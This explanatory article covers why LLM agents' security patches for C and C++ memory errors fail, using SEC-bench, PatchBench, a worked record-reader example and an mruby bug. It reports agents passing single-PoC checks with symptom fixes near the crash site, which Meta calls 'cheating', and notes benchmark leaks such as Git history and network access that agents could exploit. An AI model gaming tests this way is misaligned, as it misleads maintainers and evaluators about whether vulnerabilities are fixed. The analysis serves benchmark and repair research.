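# Why LLM agents' security patches fail even when agents are given the call stack

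## From crash report to patch

Automated vulnerability repair uses software to fix security flaws in other software with little or no human help. Much of the current work uses LLM agents, which are large language models that work in a loop with tools for reading, editing, compiling and running code. The agent usually receives a program, an input that crashes it and a crash report. The report includes the call stack, the chain of functions that the program had called and not yet left when it crashed. The agent must then fix the flaw in the source code. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 213 such tasks. The best, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97% of the tasks, but its patch passed fuller tests in only 59%.

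### Memory errors

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a vulnerability in its glossary as a weakness in a system that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Research on repairing vulnerabilities from crash reports deals mostly with memory errors in C and C++ programs. In *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, compares a memory error to asking for item 11, or item −1, from a list of ten. C and C++ do not prevent such a request, so the program may read or overwrite whatever lies next to the list. An attacker who controls the request may be able to steal data, corrupt it or run their own code.

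Three kinds of memory error are common. In a buffer overflow, the program writes or reads beyond the end of a block of memory it has reserved (a buffer). In a use after free, the program releases a block of memory and later accesses it through an old pointer (a stored address). By then, the memory may belong to another part of the program, as MITRE notes in its catalogue of software weaknesses. In a null dereference, the program follows a pointer that holds no valid address. This usually crashes the program, which is enough for an attacker who wants to take a service down.

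These errors are old and still common. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), out-of-bounds writes rank fifth, use after free seventh, out-of-bounds reads eighth and null dereferences thirteenth. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them by managing memory for the programmer. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) estimates that Google's Android system has about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++, against 0.2 for Rust. The Rust figure is rough because it rests on a single near miss in roughly five million lines, but the gap is still very large. Vander Stoep nonetheless expects C and C++ to persist, and people or automated tools will have to repair the existing code.

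### From a crash to a report

Testers find many of these errors by fuzzing, which means running a program on many invalid or random inputs and watching for failures. Better fuzzers, such as the one described in LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation, track which parts of the code their inputs reach and mutate those inputs to reach more. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. An input that triggers a vulnerability is called a proof-of-concept (PoC) input. Repair researchers have many PoCs to work with. In its 2025 announcement of the repair benchmark AutoPatchBench, Meta counted over 5,000 reproducible vulnerabilities in ARVO, a public collection drawn from OSS-Fuzz.

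A memory error may cause no visible harm when it happens, because the program may not use the overwritten byte until much later, if at all. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a set of compiler-inserted checks that stop the program at an illegal memory operation. The most widely used in this research is AddressSanitizer. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation says that the tool typically slows a program by a factor of two, and that it exits at the first error it detects because corrupt memory leaves the program in an inconsistent state, where later reports could be misleading. That first error is the first illegal access, but an earlier line of code may have made the access inevitable without doing anything illegal itself.

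The following program, invented for illustration, reads a small file whose first byte gives the length of a name. The format allows names of up to 16 characters. If the second byte is the letter B, the program fills the name with spaces. Otherwise, it reads the name from the file.

```c
 1  #include <stdio.h>
 2  #include <stdlib.h>
 3
 4  struct record { int length; char *name; };
 5
 6  void read_header(FILE *f, struct record *r) {
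 7      r->length = fgetc(f);            // accepts any length
 8  }
 9
10  void read_name(FILE *f, struct record *r) {
11      for (int i = 0; i < r->length; i++)
12          r->name[i] = fgetc(f);       // overflows once i reaches 16
13  }
14
15  void blank_name(struct record *r) {
16      for (int i = 0; i < r->length; i++)
17          r->name[i] = ' ';
18  }
19
20  int main(int argc, char **argv) {
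21      FILE *f = fopen(argv[1], "rb");
22      struct record r;
23      r.name = malloc(16);
24      read_header(f, &r);
25      if (fgetc(f) == 'B') blank_name(&r);
26      else read_name(f, &r);
27      free(r.name);
28      return 0;
29  }
```

Suppose a fuzzer produces a file that starts with the number 40 and the letter N and goes on with forty letters. `read_header` stores 40 and returns. `read_name` then copies letters into a buffer that has room for 16, and on the seventeenth the sanitizer stops the program. Its report, also invented and slightly shortened, would look like this:

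```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x602000000020
WRITE of size 1 at 0x602000000020 thread T0
    #0 in read_name record.c:12
    #1 in main record.c:26
0x602000000020 is located 0 bytes after 16-byte region
    [0x602000000010,0x602000000020)
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 in malloc
    #1 in main record.c:23
```

The top line gives the type of error. "Heap" is the area from which a program requests memory while it runs. The lines numbered #0 and #1 under "WRITE" are the call stack, with the innermost function first, and line 12 of `read_name` is the crash site. The last block is a second stack, recorded when the program reserved the buffer. For a use after free, AddressSanitizer adds a third stack, which shows where the program gave the memory back.

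`read_header` is not in the report because a call stack holds only functions that are still running, and `read_header` returned before `read_name` began. Yet line 7 is the root cause, the faulty code that first creates the invalid state behind the crash. It let a length of 40 into a program built for 16. In a program this small, the missing check could also go in `main`, which is on the stack. Larger programs can have far more code between the mistake and the crash.

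### The repair loop

*SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 64 repair tools, divides the work into analysing the vulnerability, generating a patch and validating it. An LLM agent does the same work in a cycle, using a harness, the software around the model. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes the harness as a scaffold that provides a command line and a file editor, runs the model turn after turn, and stops when the agent signals that it has finished or when its budget runs out. In PatchBench, the agent gets the sanitizer report and a container (an isolated working environment) with the source code, the PoC and the commands for building and running the program. Shen and colleagues capped spending at $5 per task for most agents.

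In a good run on the invented program, the agent might read the report and open `read_name` at line 12. The write there depends on `r->length`, so the agent would search the source for every place that sets this field and arrive at `read_header`. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a repair benchmark, treats this stage as finding both where and why the vulnerability occurs. The agent still has to decide where to edit because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the lines that contain a vulnerability may differ from the lines a programmer should change to fix it.

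The agent then edits the code and compiles it. If compilation fails, the model receives the error message and the agent tries again. If the program builds, the agent replays the PoC. If this produces another sanitizer report, the agent returns to searching and editing. Otherwise, it runs the project's own tests, if there are any. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) describe the agent repeating this cycle until every available check passes.

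Retrying helps agents produce more patches that compile and stop the crash. Meta built a simple patch generator that retried after a failed build or a repeated crash, and started afresh when a line of attempts made no progress. With the model Llama 4 Maverick, it produced 73 patches that passed both checks, 44 of them at the first attempt, and the total was still rising at the tenth round. But Meta saw more "cheating", patches that stopped the crash without fixing the underlying problem, when the model retried within the same line of attempts.

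Meta's generator could not search the code. It extracted the functions named on the call stack, showed them to the model and told it to assume the bug was in one of them. For the invented crash, it would have supplied `read_name` and `main` but not `read_header`. An agent with a search tool can look further, but the loop doesn't require it to. If the agent only limits the copy in `read_name` to 16 characters, the program compiles, the PoC runs without triggering a crash report, and the loop ends as it would after a proper repair.

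### What a correct patch has to do

A correct patch must remove the fault, cover every route by which an input can reach it, and keep the program's normal behaviour. Three possible edits to the invented program show how a patch can meet some of these requirements but not others.

| Edit | PoC: length 40, name from file | Length 40, blank name | Valid name of 16 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| In `read_name`, stop copying at 16 | No crash | Still overflows | Works |
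| In `read_header`, reject lengths of 16 or more | No crash | No crash | Wrongly rejected |
| In `read_header`, reject lengths above 16 | No crash | No crash | Works |

Stopping the copying in `read_name` is a symptom fix because it ends the observed crash but leaves the underlying fault in place. A file with the same bad length and the letter B still overflows the buffer through `blank_name`. Such a file is a PoC variant, a different input that triggers the same vulnerability. Rejecting lengths of 16 or more prevents both overflows, but it also rejects a 16-character name that the program should accept. Rejecting that name is a regression. The name is a benign input, one that triggers no error and that the program should still handle as intended after the patch. Only the check for lengths above 16 prevents both overflows and still accepts the name. It is a root-cause fix because it removes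 the fault that creates the invalid state.

Shen and colleagues' definition of a valid patch includes the demands about routes and behaviour. Any input that triggered the target error before the patch must no longer trigger a sanitizer error, whether the program rejects the input or handles it properly. On inputs that a correctly repaired version accepts, the patched program must produce equivalent output without new errors. It is harder to test whether a patch has removed the fault. Separate limits in `read_name` and `blank_name` could stop every input from overflowing the buffer, but the record would still carry a length of 40 for the next function that relies on it. Wang and colleagues warn that a patch can pass the PoC replay and the whole test suite while the defect stays reachable by another path, and they also had security experts assess patches.

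Shen and colleagues describe a real case of the same problem in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language that compiles a script and then runs the result on a virtual machine. Because of a wrong constant, the compiler sometimes failed to pack a long list of arguments into an array. The virtual machine expected an array and read out of bounds. The agent added a check at the crash site in the virtual machine, which stopped the reported crash but left other routines that read arguments as vulnerable as before. When the first argument was itself an array, the check passed and the program continued with the wrong arguments without crashing.

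Le and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake. PHP's `range()` function crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])`, and the developers fixed the faulty check of argument types. A more defensive patch raises an error just before the crash whenever either argument is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept by converting the string '0' to a number.

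Repair studies often report how many patches were "plausible", meaning that they passed the study's automatic checks, so the strength of the term depends on those checks. Hu and colleagues use it for a patch that has passed a security check but may still not fix the vulnerability, for instance because the check covered only a few inputs. *ExploreRepair* (2026), which uses the PatchEval benchmark, calls a patch plausible if it passes the PoC test and successful if it also passes the project's unit tests. Wang and colleagues report plausible patches from an evaluation that already includes the developers' tests. Most benchmarks don't test all three demands. In *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a patch succeeded if it compiled and the sanitizer no longer reported the vulnerability on the original PoC, a test that all three edits in the table would pass.

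## The benchmark that gave agents the call stack

In June 2025, Lee and colleagues reported that the best agent patched 34% of 200 real vulnerabilities in their benchmark, SEC-bench. Every task included the call stack from the crash, and they took the low score as evidence that security repair is complex. Fifteen months later, a newer agent passed 97.3% of an enlarged version of the benchmark. Neither figure measures how well agents find the cause of a crash.

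### From 38,201 records to 200 cases

Lee and colleagues wanted to present vulnerabilities as maintainers encounter them, in bug reports that may be incomplete or wrong. They considered ARVO, the collection drawn from OSS-Fuzz, too tidy because it supplies a tested PoC with every bug. They began with 38,201 records in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, and searched bug trackers for the original reports. They found enough documentation for 4,836 of them, and 898 of those had a sanitizer report. Each case has a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

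Reproducing an old bug is laborious. The PoC may be missing or broken, and the crash may depend on a particular compiler setting or library version. Lee and colleagues gave this work to a team of LLM agents. A builder agent compiled the old version of the program. An exploiter agent took the PoC from the bug report, or wrote one, and had to trigger the sanitizer error described in the report. A fixer agent then picked the relevant changes out of the maintainers' commits (recorded changes to the code) and combined them into a reference patch. If it found no usable commit, it wrote a patch itself. The builder succeeded in 81.7% of cases, the exploiter in 39.4% of the cases the builder passed on, and the fixer in 69.2% of the cases the exploiter passed on. That left 200 cases, at an average cost of $0.87 each.

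Two of the researchers then checked the cases by hand. They deleted any fix a developer had pasted into a bug report, because an agent could have copied it, but kept the rest of the discussion. They also compared the reference patches with the official ones to make sure none simply removed the vulnerable code. Automated checks found 17 cases where the patch did not apply or the PoC did not behave as expected, and the researchers looked for a better starting version of the program for these.

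This procedure favours bugs that an agent can reproduce. PHP supplied 48 of the 898 candidates but only two of the final 200 cases, because the exploiter rarely managed to trigger PHP's bugs. Five projects supplied 132 of the 200: the media toolkit gpac, ImageMagick, mruby, libredwg and the JavaScript engine njs. The programs average 482,000 lines of code, but the reference patches change an average of 17 lines in 1.3 files, so an agent that knew what to change would usually have had little to write.

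### The task and the test

For each patching task, the agent received a container with the source code, commands for building the program and replaying the PoC, and a description of the vulnerability that included the call stack. Conference slides by Lee and colleagues also list the PoC files as inputs. The description was usually the original bug report, including whatever the reporter and developers had written about the bug. It averaged 921 words, nearly five times as long as the average task in SWE-bench, a widely used test of agents on ordinary software bugs. The difference was mostly due to the detailed crash information.

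The prompt included instructions to analyse the root cause, consider two or three possible fixes and check for side effects. But it defined the task more narrowly, as making minimal changes so that the "crash points" in the report "are not triggered". The agent could replay the PoC before submitting. To be scored a success, a patch only had to compile and pass that same replay.

Such a test is useful because it is automatic, gives the same result each time for most memory errors, and needs no expert to read the patch. Lee and colleagues also point out that DARPA, the US defence research agency, relied on sanitizers in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. But a patch can meet the narrow definition of the task without following the rest of the prompt.

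### The 2025 results

Lee and colleagues tested three harnesses: SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider. To save money, they ran only one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on all 200 cases. OpenHands patched 34.0% of them, and SWE-agent also patched more than 30%. For a wider comparison, they ran each harness with three models on 80 of the cases. These are the shares that each combination patched:

| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
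|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 33.8% | 26.2% | 31.2% |
| OpenHands | 31.2% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Aider | 20.0% | 11.2% | 17.5% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because results vary between runs. When Lee and colleagues ran SWE-agent with o3-mini five times, it patched 30.0% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 7.9%. Larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance. Given the same bug reports and call stacks, o3-mini patched 25 of the 80 cases in SWE-agent and 10 in OpenHands, so the software around the model probably accounts for most of the difference.

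### Three explanations for the failures

Lee and colleagues wanted to explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored over 60% on a version of SWE-bench, did so much worse on vulnerabilities. They note that agents struggled to write correct patches even though the call stack often provides hints about which files and functions to review. They give three reasons. An agent has to find the root cause in a large codebase. It has to trace data flow and control flow (how values and execution move through the program) to see how an attack works. It also has to write a precise fix that preserves the program's features and introduces no new vulnerabilities.

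All three are fair descriptions of what makes repair hard, but the experiment does not show that they caused the failures. Lee and colleagues never ran the agents without the call stack, so the results can't show whether the stack helped, made no difference, or led agents to the wrong functions.

*VulnResolver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) comes closest to a comparison. It describes a repair tool of the same name, which patched 63.8% of the 80-case set when given only the sanitizer's output and 75.0% when given the full bug report. Both inputs normally contain a call stack, so the experiment measures what a human account of the bug adds to the stack, not what the stack itself contributes.

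The third reason, the difficulty of preserving features, can explain very little of the 2025 score. Under the published criteria, a patch that disabled half the program would have counted as a success if it compiled and stopped the crash. The scoring script may be slightly stricter. Of the 63 patches Zhang and colleagues chose that triggered no sanitizer error, three still failed, which they attributed to broken functionality. Even so, the test was not designed to catch regressions, so few of the recorded failures are likely to be regressions.

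### How the patches failed

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures on the 80 cases into four types, and suggested a cause for each.

| Failure | Suggested cause | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | The agent had to read too much code and ran out of budget | Aider, especially with GPT-4o |
| Malformed patch | Repeated attempts produced an oversized patch with formatting errors | OpenHands |
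| Compile error | The patch introduced mistakes such as mismatched types, and the agent hit its limit while correcting them | SWE-agent, especially with o3-mini |
| Crash not stopped | The agent misidentified the root cause | SWE-agent |

Only the last row describes a wrong diagnosis. Malformed patches made up 62% of OpenHands' failures, or about 120 of its 193 failed attempts across the three models. The evaluator could not apply these patches, so it never tested the fixes they contained. A good part of OpenHands' low score therefore came from a formatting problem that another harness, Aider, had already solved. Aider produced no malformed patches because it records its edits through the version-control tool Git, which handles the format.

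The breakdown does not establish that those agents understood the bugs. It records the step at which an attempt failed, and an agent that had gone wrong earlier could fail at any step. On one vulnerability in gpac, CVE-2023-0358, OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines, while SWE-agent and Aider each changed fewer than ten. An agent may produce a patch that large because it has not found the cause and keeps trying things. Compile errors and exhausted budgets could also hide wrong diagnoses.

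Lee and colleagues give one example of a misidentified cause, CVE-2022-1201 in mruby. A script that used Ruby's `super` keyword, which calls a parent class's version of a method, caused a null dereference in `mrb_vm_exec`, the function that executes compiled scripts. SWE-agent attributed the problem to one file, but the reference patch changed three. The agent's patch compiled but did not fix the vulnerability. This failure fits their first two explanations, although a three-file fix is unusual in this benchmark, where the average is 1.3 files. They do not report how many of the other failed patches had the same cause.

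Root causes that lie off the call stack cannot explain most of the failures either. Shen and colleagues later examined the enlarged benchmark and found that the developer patch lay outside the stack in 92 of 300 tasks. At a similar rate, this would be true of about 61 of the original 200. OpenHands with Claude failed 132 tasks, so even if it failed all 61 of these, it would also have failed about half of the remaining tasks, in which the stack included a function that the developers changed.

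Some of the SEC-bench researchers now think the call stack gives agents too much help. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that the sanitizer traces in the earlier benchmark can name the vulnerable function, which removes an uncertainty that security engineers face. The objection is reasonable for roughly two thirds of the enlarged set, by Shen and colleagues' count, but it is a judgement about the task. *SEC-bench Pro* does not measure how much the traces helped, because it asks agents to write PoCs and does not test patching.

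### From 34% to 97%

Scores rose quickly once researchers built better tools around newer models. VulnResolver patched 67.5% of the 200 cases, about twice the 2025 record. On the 80-case set, Zhang and colleagues also ran several tools with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. OpenHands patched 20.0%, SWE-agent 37.5%, an earlier repair agent called PatchAgent 57.5%, and VulnResolver 75.0%.

VulnResolver leaves less to the model's discretion than SWE-agent does. It follows a fixed sequence of finding the relevant code, writing five candidate patches and choosing one. Before the sequence starts, one agent gathers related code from the project. Another inserts assertions, which check that a condition holds at a given line, and replays the PoC to see which ones fail. The fixed sequence alone patched 48.8% of the cases, and adding the two agents' reports raised this to 75.0%.

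The reports raised the score from 48.8% to 52.5% when used only to find the code to edit, and to 70.0% when used only to write the patch. This gives Lee and colleagues some support, since a better analysis of the bug did produce more successful patches. It also suggests that finding the right file or function was a smaller obstacle than working out what to do there. But the test accepts any edit that stops the crash, including one at the crash site, so it may understate how much the location matters.

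Some of the gain came from testing candidate patches rather than from analysis. VulnResolver patched 62.5% when it chose among its five candidates by majority vote alone, and 75.0% when it first discarded those that still crashed on the PoC, which is the benchmark's own test. That filtering accounts for ten of its 60 successes.

By September 2026, Shen and colleagues had run Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on the enlarged benchmark, whose 300 tasks come from both CVE records and OSS-Fuzz. It passed 292 of them (97.3%), scored by replaying the original PoC. The model, the harness and some of the tasks were new, and the spending limit was $5 per task, compared with $1.50 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the higher score.

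Weaknesses in the setup may also have inflated scores. Le and colleagues, who surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets, found that SEC-bench leaves each project's full Git history in place, where an agent may be able to look up the real fix. Its containers also allow outgoing network connections. A more capable agent is better placed to exploit both weaknesses. Separately, models may have memorized published fixes during training.

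Even without such leaks, a score of 97.3% on this test would be hard to interpret. A patch that fails is certainly inadequate, so the test was informative in 2025, when 66% of attempts failed. Some of the 34% that passed may also have been symptom fixes, because passing doesn't prove that a patch repairs the vulnerability. When an agent passes 292 of 300 tasks, the test rules out only eight patches and provides little information about the rest.

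Shen and colleagues found reasons to doubt many of those patches. Codex changed a function on the call stack in 81% of its patches. Among the 92 tasks where the developers had fixed the bug elsewhere, 64% of its patches still changed a function on the stack and passed. Such an edit can be valid, since a bug can have more than one correct repair, but a guard near the crash is also the easiest way to stop a single PoC. The mruby symptom fix described earlier was a patch for a SEC-bench task.

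Le and colleagues found that the same gap persisted as models improved. They ran three successive Claude models on their own set of 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust, and checked each patch against both the PoC and the tests that the developers had added with their own fix. The share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 77.7% with the oldest model to 90.2% with the newest, while the share that passed the developers' tests rose from 43.8% to 60.7%. With the newest model, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash still failed the developers' tests, and all of these would have counted as successes on SEC-bench.

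## What a call stack shows and what it omits

When a program calls a function, it adds an entry, or frame, to the call stack. The frame records where in the calling function execution should resume. When the function returns, the program discards the frame and reuses its memory for the next call. The stack is therefore a poor history of what the program did before it crashed, because it contains only unfinished calls.

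### Functions that have returned

*CrashLocator* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), a study of crashes in Firefox and other Mozilla programs, gives a small example of this problem. A function called `f11` crashes while reading an element of an array, and the stack lists `f11` and the three unfinished calls that led to it. But the array came from `f17`, which `f11` had called on the previous line, and `f17` had received its input from `f16`. At least five functions that could have produced the bad data had returned before the crash, so the stack doesn't list them.

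The stack helps narrow the search. Each frame gives the line where its function was waiting for a call to finish. In the example, `f1` calls `f3` and then `f4`. Since `f3` is still on the stack, `f4` has not yet run and can't be the cause. Someone with the source code can start from the waiting line in each listed function and work back through the earlier calls, though a large program may have a great many of them.

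### Values and where they came from

The frames in a sanitizer report give function names, files and line numbers, but not the values that one function passed to another. The invented report shown earlier does not include the value of `r->length`, which was 40. A reader can work out that `i` had reached 16, because the illegal write fell just past the end of a 16-byte block, but would have to inspect the input file or run the program again to find `r->length`. Reports from users' computers also omit these values. Wu and colleagues print part of a 66-frame Firefox stack in which one entry gives the types of a function's parameters but not their values.

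Even if the call stack showed the value of `r->length`, it would not show which function set it. Suppose the invented program had another function, `apply_settings`, that ran after `read_header` and could also change `r->length`. In one run, `read_header` stores 40 and `apply_settings` doesn't change it. In another, `read_header` stores a harmless 10 and `apply_settings` replaces it with 40. The faulty code is different in each run, but the call stacks are identical because both functions have returned by the time `read_name` overflows the buffer.

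Some of the outermost frames in the Firefox stack belong to the browser's message loop, which takes tasks from a queue and runs them. The code that queued a task has usually returned before the task starts, so following the stack outwards leads to the loop instead of the code that requested the work.

### What allocation and free stacks recover

The allocation and free stacks in an AddressSanitizer report show some of this history. Kumushi, the repair agent built by Wang and colleagues, adds functions from the allocation stack to its search when the error is spatial, meaning an access outside the bounds of a block. When the error is temporal, meaning an access after the program has freed the block, it adds functions from the free stack as well.

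The functions that allocated or freed the memory involved in a crash may have returned long before it, so the crash stack can omit them. A report that also includes the allocation and free stacks can help locate the mistake. The allocation stack identifies the code that requested too small a buffer, and the free stack identifies the code that released an object too early.

But allocation and free stacks are also call stacks, so they have the same limits. If a function returns the wrong size and its caller then reserves the memory, the allocation stack contains the caller but not the function that got the size wrong. In a use after free, freeing the object may have been correct, and the mistake may be in a function that kept an old pointer to it. That function might not appear on any of the three stacks. In the invented program, the allocation stack leads to line 23, where `main` correctly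 reserves 16 bytes, and doesn't show the missing check in `read_header`. A null dereference involves no block of memory, so its report has no allocation or free stack.

### How often the fix is on the stack

Wang and colleagues treat every function on the crash stack as a possible source of the bug. To support this, they cite a finding that roughly 60% of fixes changed a function on the stack, which they attribute to a 2011 study of Firefox crash reports by Dhaliwal, Khomh and Zou. The evidence is old and comes from a single browser, but other studies from the period reported broadly similar figures.

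The oldest of these studies, *Do Stack Traces Help Developers Fix Bugs?* (Schröter, Bettenburg and Premraj, 2010), compares the stack traces in bug reports for Eclipse, a programming environment written in Java, with the code that developers changed to fix the bugs. *Locating Crashing Faults based on Crash Stack Traces* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) makes a similar comparison for two versions of Firefox, and Wu and colleagues do so for three test releases of Firefox 4.0. The last row below comes from Shen and colleagues' count of developer patches in the enlarged SEC-bench.

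| Study | Program | Bugs | Fix in a function on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröter and colleagues | Eclipse | 3,940 | 59% |
| Gong and colleagues | Firefox 3.6 | 61 | 52% |
| Gong and colleagues | Firefox 4.0 | 42 | 43% |
| Wu and colleagues | Firefox 4.0 test releases | 51 | 61% |
| Shen and colleagues | SEC-bench (C and C++ programs) | 300 | 69% |

These percentages are only loosely comparable. Schröter and colleagues counted a match with any trace in a bug report, and about a third of the reports with traces contained more than one, which raises the chance of a match. The Firefox samples are small, so the gap between 43% and 61% could be largely chance. SEC-bench's figure may be higher partly because it uses sanitizers. Without a sanitizer, a browser may keep running after the first illegal access until something visibly fails, and by then more functions have returned.

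When the fix is on the stack, it is usually near the top, where the error occurred. In Eclipse, 40% of the on-stack fixes changed the top function, and 80% changed one of the top six. The median trace had 25 frames. Counting fixes outside the stack as well, only about 24% of the fixes in the study changed the function that crashed.

Finding a fix outside the functions on the stack can mean searching far more code. Gong and colleagues measured this for Firefox 3.6 by starting with the functions on the stack and adding the functions they could call, one step at a time. The stack supplied 36 functions and covered 32 of the 61 faults. The first step added 624 functions and found eight more faults, and the second added 964 functions and found five. After nine steps, seven faults were still missing for Firefox 3.6, and 14 of 42 were still missing for Firefox 4.0.

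Human developers also seem to find bugs harder when the fix is not on the stack. Eclipse bugs with a fix on the stack had a median lifetime of 2.7 days, compared with 4.1 days for the others. The difference may not be due to the stack itself, since a bug with a distant cause may be difficult for other reasons too.

### How PatchBench selects off-stack bugs

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, published in September 2026, entirely from bugs that developers patched in code outside the crash stack. They chose these bugs so that an agent could not find the place to repair just by reading the stack.

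Shen and colleagues began with bugs from ARVO and identified the functions that developers had changed to fix each one. Where developers had edited a macro or a data structure instead, the team used the functions that referred to it while the PoC was running. They kept a bug only if these functions were absent from the crash stack.

On its own, this rule would admit a bug whose fix belongs in a small helper function that returned just before the crash. A second rule excludes many such bugs. Shen and colleagues ran the PoC and recorded two call stacks, one when the program first reached a function that the developers had changed and one at the crash. They then calculated a trace overlap score, which is the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of functions:

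ρ = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

Here P is the set of functions on the stack when the program first reaches the patch site, and C is the set on the crash stack. The score is the number of functions that appear on both stacks divided by the number that appear on at least one. It runs from 0, when the stacks share no functions, to 1, when they contain the same functions. PatchBench includes only bugs with a score of one half or less.

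Suppose an invented image viewer crashes with `main`, `open_file`, `draw_image` and `copy_row` on the stack. The score depends on which function the developers changed:

| Changed function | Stack when the program first reaches it | On both stacks | On at least one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_size` | `main`, `open_file`, `read_header`, `read_size` | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| `row_width` | `main`, `open_file`, `draw_image`, `row_width` | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

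Neither function is on the crash stack, but only the bug in `read_size` would qualify. `draw_image` calls the helper `row_width` shortly before `copy_row`, so an agent reading `draw_image` would quickly come across it.

A score of one half or less means the two stacks share no more functions than they differ by. The score therefore depends on how deeply a program nests its calls, which makes it only a rough guide to how hard it is to get from the crash to the cause. In the invented record reader, `main` calls `read_header` and then `read_name`, so the stacks share only `main` and differ by two functions. The score is 1/3, and the bug would qualify even though the two calls are close together. If the same two functions sat beneath five shared callers, the score would be 5/7 and the bug would not qualify.

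The two rules probably make PatchBench harder than an ordinary collection of crashes. Codex's 59% under the fuller tests measures its performance on off-stack bugs, not on memory errors in general. The rules govern only which bugs are included, so an agent may still edit a function on the stack, and its patch counts as valid if it passes the tests.

### Where agents make their changes

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash stack in 81% of its SEC-bench patches. The developers' patches did so in 208 of the 300 tasks, or 69%, so the agent's figure is not in itself evidence of error. A function on the stack may also contain the root cause, many lines from the line in the crash report, so editing it does not necessarily mean adding a guard at the crash site.

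The 64% figure for the 92 off-stack tasks is stronger evidence, because an agent that reproduced the developer patches would have scored zero on them. Shen and colleagues infer that agents often skip locating the vulnerability, and that testing with a single PoC rewards them for it.

But Codex did not choose which functions to change from the stack alone. It failed the PoC replay on only eight SEC-bench tasks in total, so at least 25 of its patches for the 92 off-stack tasks must have stopped the crash without changing any function on the stack. Given the overall figure of 81%, it must also have changed an on-stack function in about 85% to 88% of the other 208 tasks, over 20 percentage points more often than in the off-stack tasks. Its choice was evidently related to where the developers had made their changes, either because it analysed the bug or because it remembered the published fix.

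That 64% may also include patches that were not symptom fixes. The count includes any patch that changed functions both on and off the stack, such as a root-cause fix with an extra guard near the crash. Some on-stack repairs are also sound, such as a length check in the invented record reader's `main`.

Developers don't always choose the right location either. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a significant share of developer patches failed to address the underlying defect. Shen and colleagues also found such patches, and discarded bugs from PatchBench when the developer patch was unrelated to the root cause. An edit's location can raise suspicion that a patch fixes only a symptom, but confirming this requires examining the code.

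### CVE-2022-1276 in mruby

Shen and colleagues examine CVE-2022-1276, the mruby bug described in the first section, in this way. mruby's compiler turns a script into bytecode, simple instructions for the virtual machine. The compiler and the virtual machine must follow the same convention for passing arguments to a function. The compiler puts up to 14 arguments in separate registers, which are slots the virtual machine reads values from, but it packs 15 or more into an array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to decide which arrangement to expect.

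The bug affects assignments to part of a string, such as `s[0, 3] = "abc"`, which Ruby handles as a function call. The values in these brackets are positional arguments, which Ruby identifies by their order, but the brackets can also hold a named keyword argument. The keyword argument and the assigned value take up two places, so 13 positional arguments are enough to bring the total to 15.

The compiler function `gen_assignment` takes account of this at first. When there is a keyword argument, it sets the limit for packing at 13 positional arguments. But a later line in the same function, which decides whether to pack them, compares the number with 14. That is the right limit only when there is no keyword argument. With 13 positional arguments and a keyword argument, the program goes wrong as follows:

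1. `gen_assignment` compares 13 with 14 and leaves the arguments unpacked.
2. The keyword argument and the assigned value bring the total to 15.
3. `gen_assignment` returns, and the virtual machine later runs the finished bytecode.
4. `mrb_str_aset_m`, the function that assigns to part of a string, calls `mrb_get_args` to collect its arguments.
5. `mrb_get_args` finds 15 arguments and treats the value in the first register as a pointer to an array. It is an ordinary value, so the program reads out of bounds and AddressSanitizer stops it.

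The crash stack shows the functions from the last two steps. `gen_assignment` has already returned, so it is not on the stack, and its mistake remains only in the bytecode. An agent could read every function on the stack without finding the wrong constant.

The developers corrected the packing condition in `gen_assignment`, so the virtual machine now receives the array it requires. The agent instead added a check at the crash site that tests whether the first value is an array before the program unpacks it. In the reported crash, the value is not an array, so the check prevents the illegal read.

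The compiler still produces the same faulty bytecode. A similar assignment to part of an array, instead of a string, still causes an out-of-bounds read, because the agent protected only one of the routines that read arguments.

When the first argument is itself an array, it passes the agent's check, and the string assignment runs with the wrong arguments. This involves no illegal memory operation, so the sanitizer reports nothing.

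A stricter check of the first value would not solve this. In the case that should work, the virtual machine finds 15 arguments and an array in the first register, and it can find the same in the faulty case. Nothing about the array shows whether the compiler packed the arguments into it or the script supplied it as the first argument.

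## Tracing bad data back to its source

The call stack shows a repair agent where the program failed and which calls were unfinished. To find the root cause, the agent usually has to work backwards from the crash and trace where each suspicious value came from. This means following both data flow and control flow through the code.

### Following a value backwards

Data flow is the path a value takes through a program, from the line that produces it, through the variables, fields and arguments that carry it, to the lines that use it. In the invented record reader, the length 40 passes from `read_header` to `read_name`. Control flow is the order in which the program executes its lines, including the branches it takes and the functions it calls. In the record reader, the second byte of the file determines whether the program runs `read_name` or `blank_name`.

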